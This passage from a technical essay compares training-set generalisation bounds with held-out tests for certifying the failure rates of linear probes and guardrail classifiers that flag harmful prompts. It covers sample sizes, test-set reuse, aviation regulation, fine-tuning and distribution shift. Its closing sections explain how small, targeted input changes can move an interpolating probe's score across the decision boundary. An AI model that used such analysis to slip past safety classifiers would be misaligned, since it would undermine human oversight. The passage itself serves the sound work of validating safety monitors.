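where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. Three failures in 1,000 prompts give a limit of 0.77%, compared with an observed rate of 0.3%. Supporting 0.01% with three failures takes about 78,000 prompts. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, point out that no test can give a tighter limit for outcomes that are simply right or wrong. People often use a simpler formula, the Chernoff bound, which would give 0.94% here.

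Wrong labels also affect the test less than they affect the bound. If annotators mislabel 5% of the prompts, a perfect detector will disagree with about 10 of the 200 test labels. The binomial limit is then 8.3%, whereas no valid bound on squared loss can go below 19%. The engineer can lower the binomial limit by having experts recheck the 200 test labels, which is much less work than rechecking the whole training set.

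A held-out test can also target the failure that matters, which is missing a harmful request. If the engineer draws 300 harmful requests at random and the probe catches all of them, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 1% of harmful requests, however rare they are in the traffic. The width bound, by contrast, gets weaker as harmful requests get rarer.

The weakness of testing is that lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. For example, Anthropic's first search for incidents, described earlier, covered 141,000 transcripts, and the later one covered about 481 million. If someone drew 141,000 transcripts at random from the larger set and found no failures, the 95% limit on the failure rate would be about 0.002%, which still allows about 10,000 failures among the 481 million.

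### How many examples the theorem needs

The width theorem holds only if its error term β is at most 1. Writing k for the number of directions split off and C for the constant in β, we can solve this condition for the number of training examples:

n ≥ C² · (√log(1/δ) + √k)².

At 95% confidence, √log(1/δ) is 1.73, and the constants of 66 from Koehler and colleagues and 32 from Zhou and colleagues give the minimum sample sizes below. The last column shows what a test of the same size could certify with no failures.

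| Constant | Directions split off | Training examples needed | Limit from an error-free test of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0 | 13,000 | 0.023% |
| 66 | 10 | 104,000 | 0.003% |
| 32 | 0 | 3,100 | 0.10% |
| 32 | 10 | 24,500 | 0.012% |

The theorem starts to apply at these sizes, where β is 1, so the factor 1 + β doubles the bound. Reducing that factor to 1.1 takes a hundred times as many examples, or about 307,000 in the most favourable case.

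A probe with 4,096 weights can't in general interpolate more than 4,096 examples, so only the third row applies to it. Even there, the result is useless if all directions have equal variance. With a noise level of 0.19 and true scores of variance 0.81, as before, the interpolating probe trained on 3,100 prompts has a population loss of about 0.96, because it has few spare directions over which to spread the noise. The main term of the bound is about 1.6, and the theorem roughly doubles it, whereas a probe that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1.

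The constants probably reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of real models. In the simulations described earlier, with 200 to 600 examples, the main term followed the true loss closely, and someone may prove the theorem with a smaller constant. Until then, an engineer who reports only the main term is estimating the loss rather than certifying it.

### A limit that better constants would not remove

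Suppose the constants were perfect and the bound consisted only of its main term, ‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n. Write q for the mean squared output of the probe on fresh inputs, which equals wᵀΣw. No direction has a variance above ‖Σ‖, so

q ≤ ‖Σ‖ · ‖w‖².

Dividing by ‖Σ‖ gives a lower limit on ‖w‖², and substituting this into the main term gives

‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n ≥ q · r(Σ)/n,

where r(Σ) = Tr Σ / ‖Σ‖ is the effective rank. If the outputs are close to ±1, q is close to 1. The bound is then at least about r(Σ)/n, compared with 3/m for an error-free test.

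Shrinking the outputs doesn't help. With labels of ±1, the squared loss is at least (1 − √q)² whenever q is below 1, so a loss of 1% requires a q of at least 0.81. Certifying an error rate of 1% through the unsplit bound therefore takes at least 81 · r(Σ) training examples. If 4,096 directions share the variance equally, that is about 330,000 examples, compared with 300 for the held-out test.

The bound would need fewer examples than the test only if r(Σ) were below 4, meaning that a single direction has more than a quarter of the variance. But then the radius term, which allows for an unlucky draw of the data, becomes important. At 95% confidence, that term alone contributes at least 12.9 · q/n, so the full theorem would need more than 1,000 examples to certify 1% even if β were zero.

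Benign overfitting makes this worse because, without a split, it requires the other effective rank, R(Σ), to be much larger than n. Koehler and colleagues cite the inequality r(Σ)² ≥ R(Σ), so r(Σ) must exceed √n and the bound must exceed q/√n. For this reason alone, a 1% certificate needs more than 6,500 training examples.

A covariance split weakens this argument because the inequality then involves only Σ₂ and the part of the output that comes from its directions, and that part may be small if the signal lies in Σ₁. However, splitting off ten directions raises the minimum sample size to 24,500. The split also does not change the problem with scores near the boundary, which raised the number of examples needed for a 1% certificate to 4.8 million in the earlier noiseless case.

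### The same contest with other training-set bounds

The width bound is one of many bounds computed from training data, and tests usually beat the others as well. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommended that researchers switch to the test-set bound when reporting classification results. He added that training-set bounds can sometimes motivate new learning algorithms.

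PAC-Bayes bounds are among the tightest alternatives. They don't need Gaussian inputs, only independent examples and a bounded loss. The engineer fixes a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, and training moves it to a new distribution. KL measures how far it has moved. If models drawn from the new distribution make no training errors, a standard version of the bound says that their average failure rate p satisfies

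−log(1 − p) ≤ (KL + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

With 1,000 examples and a KL of 100, the limit at 95% confidence is about 10%. If the KL is zero, training learned nothing from the data, so the whole training set acts as a test set. The limit is still 0.71%, compared with 0.30% from a held-out test of the same size. Foong and colleagues discuss whether the extra logarithm that causes this gap can be removed, a question open since 2002.

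They also asked whether PAC-Bayes could give tighter guarantees than a held-out test when data are scarce. With only 30 to 60 examples, holding some back noticeably harms the model, while a PAC-Bayes bound allows training on all of them. They built artificial classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and optimised nearly everything for tight guarantees, including the starting distribution and the form of the bound. PAC-Bayes was then competitive with the Chernoff test bound, but the exact binomial limit still gave better guarantees. They cite similar earlier results. Langford found that test bounds were tighter with about 145 examples, and a group that studied PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks stated that a test set would have given tighter bounds.

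*Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) proves a theorem for combining any training-set bound with any test-set bound. The simplest combination is to compute each at half the permitted failure probability and report the smaller. Halving the probability raises the limit given by an error-free test from 3.0/m to 3.7/m, so the combination is worthwhile only if the training-set bound has a realistic chance of being the smaller one.

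### What the bound offers that a test does not

The width bound needs no held-out test data, so every labelled prompt can be used for training. The benefit depends on how much the extra training data improves the model. In the running example with equal variances, training on 1,200 prompts instead of 1,000 lowers the population loss only from 0.86 to 0.84, so holding back 200 prompts does little harm. It does more harm when labels are scarce. With 30 labelled prompts, an engineer who holds back ten loses a third of the training data and can certify a failure rate of 26% at best. A bound from training data would be most valuable here, but the width theorem doesn't apply below about 3,100 examples, and even the explicit version made of observable quantities needs 1,350.

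The bound also covers every low-norm interpolator at once. Koehler and colleagues find this reassuring because practical training methods may not reach the exact minimum-norm solution. A test certifies only the models tested, but its limit on the failure rate rises slowly as more models are included. To be 95% confident about all of 100 models, the engineer allows each a failure probability of 0.05% instead of 5%, which raises the limit for a model without failures from 3.0/m to 7.6/m. For a probe retrained every night for a year, the limit is 8.9/m, or less than 1% with 1,000 test prompts, provided that no test result influences a later version.

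The third advantage is that the theory explains why a model predicts well or badly. An engineer can't tell from a failure rate of 8% whether to collect more prompts, relabel the old ones or change the norm. The noise floor and the conditions for benign overfitting help with that choice. For example, nobody could have learned from testing a probe trained on 1,000 prompts that interpolating 4,000 can make it far worse.

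The bound is most useful for planning before training. As a certificate, it would be more useful than a held-out test if a model had already used all the available data, retraining were too expensive and nobody could get more examples from the same source. A linear probe takes about a second to retrain, so an engineer can nearly always hold back some prompts for testing. The bound could also be preferable if a model changed constantly in response to its mistakes, because that feedback makes a test less reliable.

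### Choosing a model after seeing its results

The binomial limit assumes that the model doesn't depend on the test prompts. Suppose an engineer trains 100 probes, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 300 prompts. Each probe has about a 5% chance of having no failures. If the probes fail independently, at least one is almost certain to have none. An engineer who reports only that probe, and uses the limit for a single candidate, will claim a failure rate below 1%. The corrected limit for 100 candidates is 2.5%.

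The width bound holds for any weight vector the engineer chooses after seeing the data, but it doesn't cover a choice among representations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with its own distribution of activations, so the theorem has to be applied to each layer separately. An engineer who computes the bound at all 32 layers and reports the lowest has to divide the failure probability by 32. With the constant of 32 and no split, this raises the minimum sample size from 3,100 to 6,600, which is more prompts than the probe can generally interpolate. The limit from an error-free test grows by the same factor, from 3.0/m to 6.5/m, but remains small.

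Patching undermines a held-out test more than selection does. Suppose a probe fails on 3 of 1,000 test prompts, and the engineer adds those three to the training data and retrains. An interpolator gets them right by construction, so a second run on the same 1,000 prompts will probably show no failures and appear to support a limit of 0.30%, though the failure rate on new prompts may have hardly changed. The engineer needs fresh test prompts and also has to account for the number of attempts. If each round uses 300 fresh prompts and the patches achieve nothing, a probe with a failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of showing no failures in at least one of ten rounds.

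One remedy is to allow a failure probability of 2.5% in the first round and halve it each round after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To certify a limit of 1%, the fifth round then needs about 650 prompts without a failure instead of 300. Another remedy is to keep the test prompts secret. If a colleague reports only "pass" or "fail" and the process stops at the first pass, the engineer has seen only "fail" before submitting each new version, so the test prompts can't influence the versions. For up to ten versions, the same secret test set supports a limit of 5.3/m.

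An ordinary held-out test is invalid if its data also guide training. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict whether an AI system's output is safe, and use separate labelled examples to estimate how reliable its predictions are. Because these "internal test data" also guide further training, they use a stricter procedure called conservative testing. They prove that, under certain conditions, the system keeps unsafe outputs below a rate chosen by the user, such as 1% for a chatbot. They also show that more internal test data lets the system perform better at the same level of safety.

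Here the width bound has an advantage, because it remains valid after any number of patches. The patched training set is no longer a random sample, since the engineer added prompts on which the probe had failed. But the engineer can retrain on all the prompts and compute the bound from the original random sample alone, as with the templates discussed earlier.

### Copies on both sides of the split

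If a test prompt is a copy of a training prompt, an interpolator reproduces the training label, and the test measures memory. Suppose 40% of the test prompts are slight variations of training prompts. If the probe gets all of these right and fails on 2% of the others, the measured failure rate is 1.2%, but the failure rate on entirely new prompts is 2%.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but prompts built from a shared template require more care, since shuffling them puts versions of the same request into both the training and test sets. The engineer can avoid this by putting all prompts from a template in the same set.

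Copies within the test set don't inflate the score, but they reduce the number of independent trials. A test of 1,000 prompts from 100 templates counts as only 100 trials, so if there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. If the 18 prompt types in XSTest are the independent units, a probe that makes no errors on the entire set could still err on up to 15% of such types. Copies in the training set weaken the width bound in the same way, and both methods apply only to further prompts from the source that the engineer sampled.

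### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under objective LM-04, "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation, and wants a limit on this gap at a stated confidence. A model that fits its training data exactly has no training error, so the gap equals its operational error.

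EASA illustrates the idea with a classical bound on the gap,

√((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 4,096 weights, d is 4,096. Limiting the gap to one percentage point would take about 500 million training examples.

EASA acknowledges, based on a 2020 study it conducted with the Swiss company Daedalean, that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open the possibility that applicants could use sharper bounds later. For now, it suggests bounds obtained during testing, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training set. So in practice an applicant can meet the objective with a held-out test.

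For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data points with the training or validation data. If the test reveals a shortcoming and the applicant changes the model or the data, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may have to create a new one. EASA also requires applicants to assess whether their data are complete and representative before they derive any bound. To be representative, it expects examples to be drawn independently and from the right distribution, which the binomial limit and the width theorem also assume.

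EASA commissioned a further study, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), to find out which methods work in practice. Researchers from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis computed several bounds for three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so models that score better on them tend to predict worse. The width theorem concerns linear predictors, so this doesn't contradict it, but it is a reason not to rank networks by their norms. The consortium recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulations and analysis of individual errors, including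 how the errors of a 95% accurate model are distributed.

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA also invited comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026).

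The width bound might be preferable to a test in a few situations, and one is when a system continues learning in operation. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept such systems, and applicants have to confirm that theirs cannot do this. Every model Issue 02 covers is therefore fixed, and the applicant can test it before it flies.

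## From linear models to fine-tuned networks

The width theorem covers linear models, but many safety classifiers are fine-tuned language models. How much of the theorem applies to them depends on how much of the network changes during fine-tuning.

### Probes on a frozen network

A probe is a nonlinear function of the prompt's text because the network that computes the activations is nonlinear, but the theorem needs linearity only in the weights that the probe's training adjusts. If the developer finished the network before anyone drew the labelled prompts, the network is a fixed function that turns each prompt into a vector. Independent prompts then give independent vectors, and a fresh prompt gives a vector from the same distribution. The theorem therefore applies if that distribution is close enough to Gaussian.

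This reasoning fails if the network depends on the labelled prompts. Suppose it memorised all 1,000 of them with their labels during pretraining, so that one activation equals the label on these prompts and zero on all others. A probe that puts a weight of 1 on this activation and ignores the rest has no training error. If the other activations have a total variance of 100, the norm formula gives a loss of about 0.1. On new prompts the probe outputs zero, so its true loss is 1.

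Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, point out that this condition concerns only the labelled sample, not its source. Pretraining on general text about poisons is therefore allowed, and it helps because the probe then has less to learn. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of their benchmarks appearing in the training data of the models they used, and an engineer who works with public prompts can rarely say more. The engineer can again avoid the problem by computing the bound only from prompts written after the network's release. Contamination misleads a held-out test in the same way, so it favours neither method.

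### Fine-tuning as a linear model

Fine-tuning changes the network's own weights θ, starting from the pretrained values θ₀. If the changes are small, the output for a prompt x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨g(x), θ − θ₀⟩,

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in θ − θ₀. The fine-tuned network then behaves like a probe with the gradient g(x) as its input and the pretrained network's errors, rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀), as its targets. As with a probe that starts from earlier weights, the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ replaces ‖w‖, and the squared length of the gradient replaces that of the activation vector.

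For a network with 8 billion weights, g(x) has 8 billion coordinates, but the calculation needs only the inner products Kᵢⱼ = ⟨g(xᵢ), g(xⱼ)⟩ between training prompts. This n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The smallest change of weights that fits all labels exactly has squared length rᵀK⁻¹r. If the gradients average to zero, the main term of the bound is therefore

(rᵀK⁻¹r) · E‖g(x)‖² / n.

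Halving the pretrained network's errors reduces this to a quarter. The linearised model has billions of weights, so it can also fit tens of thousands of examples exactly, far more than the probe can.

The approximation itself has a cost. Suppose the network fits its training data exactly, and its outputs differ from those of the linear model by e, in root-mean-square terms, on both training and fresh prompts. Applying the bound for nonzero training loss to the linear model and allowing for the difference twice gives, to leading order,

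√L ≤ ‖θ − θ₀‖ · √(E‖g(x)‖²/n) + 2e.

If the main term alone gives a bound of 0.19 on the loss, an e of 0.1 raises that bound to 0.40. The engineer can estimate e from unlabelled prompts, or avoid it by deploying the linear model instead of the network.

Whether language models fine-tune this way depends on the method. The kernel theory originally described randomly initialised networks of infinite width. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that prompt-based fine-tuning can follow the kernel description under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights keeps the kernel constant, so the linear behaviour partly results from a design choice. That paper also cites experiments in which linearised models did better than ordinary fine-tuned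 ones.

There is also evidence against assuming that fine-tuning is linear in general. In task arithmetic, practitioners combine skills by adding up the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. Favero (2025) argues in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that task arithmetic is not a consequence of linear fine-tuning, though that would be a natural explanation. An engineer therefore has to check the linear approximation for each fine-tuned model.

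In *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, Sun and Lin (2026) prove a bound that directly uses the distance from the starting weights. It applies to nonlinear networks with one trained hidden layer, trained with a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat minima. Suppose some weights within distance G of the starting point have a training loss of at most 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. If the network is wide enough, the expected gap between population and training loss is at most a constant times G²/n + 1/T. The inputs must be limited in length but don't need to be Gaussian.

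The bound's numerical values are less encouraging. If inputs have length at most 1 and a linear boundary separates the classes with margin γ, Sun and Lin obtain G = (2/γ) · ln T after T steps for one type of network. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 steps and the largest possible margin of 1, G²/n is 0.19, not counting the unspecified constant, and the theorem requires about 37 million hidden units. With a margin of 0.1, G²/n is 19. The result also bounds only the expected loss, averaged over training sets. Converting it to a guarantee that holds with 95% probability using Markov's inequality, the standard tool, multiplies the bound by 20.

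### Products of layer norms

No result comparable to the width theorem exists for deep networks that change substantially during training. Zhou and colleagues state that their method does not cover multi-class classification or two-layer networks, because these have vector-valued outputs. Gordon's theorem replaces a random matrix that acts on a single vector, but a hidden layer applies many weight vectors to the same input, so the proof would need a version of the theorem for matrices.

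Older norm-based bounds for deep networks start from how far a network can pull two inputs apart. Take k layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_k, and suppose that after each layer except the last the network sets negative values to zero. That operation never increases the distance between two vectors. Multiplying by Wⱼ increases it by at most the factor ‖Wⱼ‖, the largest amount by which the matrix can stretch any vector (its spectral norm). Hence

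|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

The bounds replace the linear theory's ‖w‖ with a product of this kind, usually with further factors, and divide by √n. Some use the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With a single layer, the product is ‖w‖.

The product grows quickly with depth. In a network of ten layers, each a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/4,096, each matrix has a spectral norm of about 2 and a Frobenius norm of about 64. The product of the spectral norms is about 1,000, and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 10¹⁸. Dividing the second product by √n gives a number below 1 only if n, the number of examples, exceeds 10³⁶. Yet if every layer sets negative values to zero, the network shrinks a typical input to about 1/32 of its length. The product allows for a single input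 meeting the worst case in every layer, which practically never happens.

Yiding Jiang and others compared more than a dozen generalisation bounds in a study first posted in 2019, which Gastpar and colleagues cite as showing that none was tight in every case. The consortium that advised the European aviation regulator warned that norm measures can also rank networks in the wrong order, and Nagarajan and Kolter found bounds that got worse with more data. These problems persist in larger models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes classical complexity measures as often vacuous for the weights of language models, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, attribute the failure of norm-based bounds to the large spectral norms of practical networks.

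### Why a better measure would not be enough

The impossibility result of Gastpar and colleagues, described earlier, limits any measure that might improve on the product of norms, and its proof is short.

Take d inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way, and let the source draw them with equal probability. Suppose training has seen n of them and produced a classifier that gets all n right. The true labels may agree with this classifier everywhere, in which case its error rate is zero. Or they may be unrelated to it outside the training data. It is then wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, which is a share (d − n)/(2d) of all inputs. The classifier and the training data are the same in both cases, so any formula based on them gives the same answer. In one of the two cases it must be off by at least

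(d − n)/(4d).

For a probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training prompts, that is 19 percentage points. In this construction, any formula fails for about half of the combinations of source and training method, so the problem isn't confined to one contrived source.

Knowing the training method helps only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a method learns some family of functions well, there are data sources on which no formula can determine whether it has succeeded. In one example with 11 possible labels, any two candidate functions agree on only one input in 11, so a trained model is either perfect or wrong 91% of the time. For a natural class of methods that favour a particular family of functions, no estimate has more than a 60% chance of coming within 45 percentage points of the true error rate, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two possible rates.

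Researchers can disagree about which published bounds this result covers. Gastpar and colleagues interpret it broadly, including bounds based on spectral and Frobenius norms when applied to large networks, but they acknowledge other readings. The width theorem avoids the result because it assumes Gaussian inputs. The other way to avoid it is to use a class of models too small to fit arbitrary labels.

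### Counting bits instead of measuring length

Compression bounds take the second route. Before seeing any data, the engineer fixes a way to write models as strings of bits, such that no valid string is the beginning of another. There are few short strings, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data well by luck. For an error rate or any other loss between 0 and 1, a model with a code of b bits satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

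L ≤ L̂ + √((b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior gives shorter codes more probability. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.19 for a 100-bit model. For a probe with 4,096 one-bit weights, the penalty is 1.19, which makes the bound vacuous.

Fitting noise exactly is expensive here too. If annotators flip 5% of the labels at random, the code of an interpolator has to contain the information about which ones they flipped, at least 0.29 bits per example on average. For a model with no training errors there is a sharper bound,

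L ≤ 1 − exp(−(b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n),

but with that many bits it can't typically fall below 18%, however large n is. (This calculation is original.) The floor for squared loss was 19%. Compression therefore works best for models that leave wrong labels unfitted, and the successful examples are all of that kind.

Most non-vacuous bounds for language models concern next-token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, but they required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points. Training sets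 contain far more tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough, and the bounds remained non-vacuous for models up to LLaMA2-70B.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set the current record for billion-parameter models. They encode how a model was trained instead of its final weights. The model proposes its own training samples, a second model picks among them, and the code records only the picks. This takes about one bit per parameter when there are 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient training. The bound allows a gap of

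C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C,

where C is the code length times ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ here measures how much the loss varies. With one bit per parameter and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the terms without Σ add up to 0.64. With four bits, which was the previous standard, they add up to 2.0. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8. So these bounds exclude a great deal, but a low next-token loss doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests.

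Zhu and colleagues bounded the share of tasks a model solves, which is closer to behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks in each area. They first trained a fully capable teacher, then trained a student with very few adjustable parameters to imitate it. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the student's code, not on the search that found it. To handle random outputs, they treated the random numbers behind each answer as part of the data. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training.

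### A certificate for a safety classifier

Lamb and colleagues applied the method to a safety behaviour. They fine-tuned guardrail models, language models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and bounded their error rate. The models came from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

LoRA, the usual form of efficient fine-tuning, adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Its codes were far too long, and all its bounds were vacuous. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, can use as little as one adjustable number per layer, which controls a fixed, randomly chosen change to that layer's weights. With two bits per number, each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale shared by all layers. For the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B, the numbers and the scale take 80 bits. So few bits can be enough because the guardrail already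 has most of the ability it needs. Eighty bits can describe at most 2⁸⁰ models, which can't label more than 80 inputs in every possible way. Even the smallest dataset has 792 inputs, so Gastpar and colleagues' result doesn't apply.

The table gives the range across the five models, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Measured test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
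| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

These are real certificates for a safety classifier, computed from training data alone, and they are nearly tight on the largest dataset. But the error rates they certify are far above the 1% that a safety claim might need. On BeaverTails, almost all of the remaining error comes from the classifier, so a better bound would hardly help. The certified rate also counts missed harmful content and false alarms equally.

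Other compression bounds could in principle cover safety behaviours. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) approximates a model by a small selection from a pool of concepts and adds a penalty to the bound for the selection. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, choosing 100 concepts out of 10,000 adds about 0.17 to the bound, before any allowance for the approximation. An engineer can also change only a classifier's instructions and leave its weights fixed. Lamb and colleagues note that the prompt's bits count towards the bound only if the prompt was chosen using the sample.

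A held-out test still gives tighter bounds once enough examples are held back. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with test-based bounds while varying the share of data held back. When that share was very small, the certificates were tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The test-based bounds became tighter when the share reached about 10% for the two small datasets and 1% for Aegis, or roughly 80 to 290 examples. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

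The test also lets the engineer use a better model. On Egida, ordinary LoRA had a test error of 9% to 11%, well below that of LoRA-GT, but no useful compression bound. Suppose the engineer holds back 79 of the 792 examples and the LoRA model gets 8 of them wrong. The exact binomial upper limit is then about 18%, half the best certified rate in the table for that dataset.

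## When deployment inputs differ from training inputs

The width bound and the binomial limit from a held-out test both apply to new inputs from the same source as the training data, but deployment inputs often come from elsewhere. Users bring new topics and writing styles, and developers replace the language model whose activations a probe takes as input. We can calculate the effects of such changes in the linear model, and several groups have measured them on real probes since 2025.

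### Memorised noise when the variances change

Under benign overfitting, the part of the minimum-norm interpolator that fits the noise, u, adds only about σ²n/R(Σ₂) to the loss. This is small because u is spread over many low-variance directions, so new inputs vary little along it.

Now suppose that deployment inputs have κ times as much variance in every tail direction. Everything else stays the same, including the large-variance directions, the label noise and the correct weights, which use only the large-variance directions. The trained weights don't change either, so the noise term becomes

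κ · σ²n/R(Σ₂).

With 1,000 examples and an effective rank of 100,000, n/R is 0.01. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the memorised noise adds 0.0019 to a loss of 0.19 when κ is 1. When κ is 100, it adds 0.19, which doubles the loss. The width bound still gives about 0.19, because the training data are the same. (This calculation and the later one for small changes are original.) A probe on 4,096 activations has an effective rank of at most 4,096, so with 1,000 prompts n/R is at least 0.24, and a κ of about 4 is enough to add the same 0.19.

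In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the rule for the labels alone. They assume that the inputs have the same principal directions before and after the shift, and that the rescaled coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian. If the shift multiplies the k large variances by α and the small ones by β, the noise adds, up to constant factors,

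σ² · (α · k/n + β · n/R).

A shift can therefore also reduce the loss. In one simulation, Mallinar and colleagues trained on 60 examples with ten large-variance directions, then doubled the large variances and cut the small ones to a tenth in the test data. The shift reduced the loss when there were few extra dimensions, because the cut to the small variances outweighed the increase in the large ones, but raised it when there were many, because the memorised noise was already harmless. According to the formula, the shift starts to hurt at an effective rank of about 320, but this figure is rough because the constants are unknown.

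They also tested linear interpolators on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the theorem's assumptions fail. Accuracy rose when they blurred the test images, which reduces the images' variance, and fell when they added random noise, which increases the variance in the tail. When they applied both filters, accuracy depended on the degree of overparameterisation, as the formula predicts.

The correct weights may change too, for instance if a harmless phrase becomes a code word for something dangerous. If they change from w* to v*, the loss gains the term (w* − v*)ᵀΣ′(w* − v*), where Σ′ is the covariance in deployment. No choice of interpolator removes this dependence on v*. Unlabelled deployment prompts can be used to detect a change in the variances, but not a change in the correct weights. In the example with κ = 100, the change in the variances makes inputs up to ten times longer.

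A much smaller change along u could do the same damage. With 100,000 tail directions of equal variance, multiplying the variance along u alone by 100 raises the total variance of the tail by only 0.1%. Natural shifts are unlikely to be concentrated along u, since it depends on which training labels were wrong. But because this direction exists, some very small changes to an input have large effects.

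### Small changes to an input

If we change an input by a vector δ, the score of a linear model moves by ⟨w, δ⟩. For a given length of δ, the movement is largest when δ points along w, and it then equals ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. Let the length of δ be a fraction ρ of the typical input length √(Tr Σ). The noise alone gives the minimum-norm interpolator a length of about σ√(n/Tr Σ₂). If most of the variance lies in the tail, the two traces nearly cancel, and the score can move by about

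ρσ√n.

With 5% flipped labels and 10,000 examples, this is 43.6ρ. A change of 2.3% of the typical input length can therefore move the score by 1, enough to take a score of +1 to the decision boundary. In the junk-features model with λ = 100, the correct weights have a length of 0.9, and moving their score by 1 takes an input change of about 11%. A random change is far less harmful. In a million dimensions, a random change of 2.3% typically moves the interpolator's score by 0.001.

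The calculation assumes a minimum-norm interpolator under benign overfitting and requires far more directions than the 4,096 in the running example. It also allows the activations to change in any direction, but prompt edits can produce only some of these changes.

More data makes the interpolator more sensitive to changes in its inputs. For any linear model, the largest change in the output is ρ times the square root of n times the width bound's main term. If that term stays at the noise level of 0.19, a hundredfold increase in n, to a million examples, lowers the critical input change from 2.3% to 0.23%, while the certificate for ordinary inputs looks the same.

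Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove this effect for sub-Gaussian inputs. They compare the ordinary excess loss with the worst-case excess loss, in which each new input may change by any vector of length up to ε. On average, the worst-case loss lies between

(ordinary excess loss) + ε²‖w‖²

and twice that amount. Under benign overfitting the ordinary excess loss goes to zero, but the norm grows without limit if the noise isn't too small, so the worst-case loss diverges for every fixed ε. Without label noise this doesn't happen, because the interpolator is then a projection of w* and can't be longer than w*.

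Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions on the variances and the true weights, with a penalty of any strength on the squared length, either the worst-case loss diverges or the ordinary excess loss becomes far larger than the interpolator's. An engineer might accept the larger excess loss, since the interpolator's is close to zero and a large multiple of it may still be small. Hao and Zhang find the same vulnerability in very wide two-layer networks that behave like linear models during training.

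Fitting noise doesn't always make a model fragile. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) show that a linear classifier trained against moderate worst-case input changes can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal error, both with and without such changes at test time. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because Chen, Cao and Gu's result concerns low noise.

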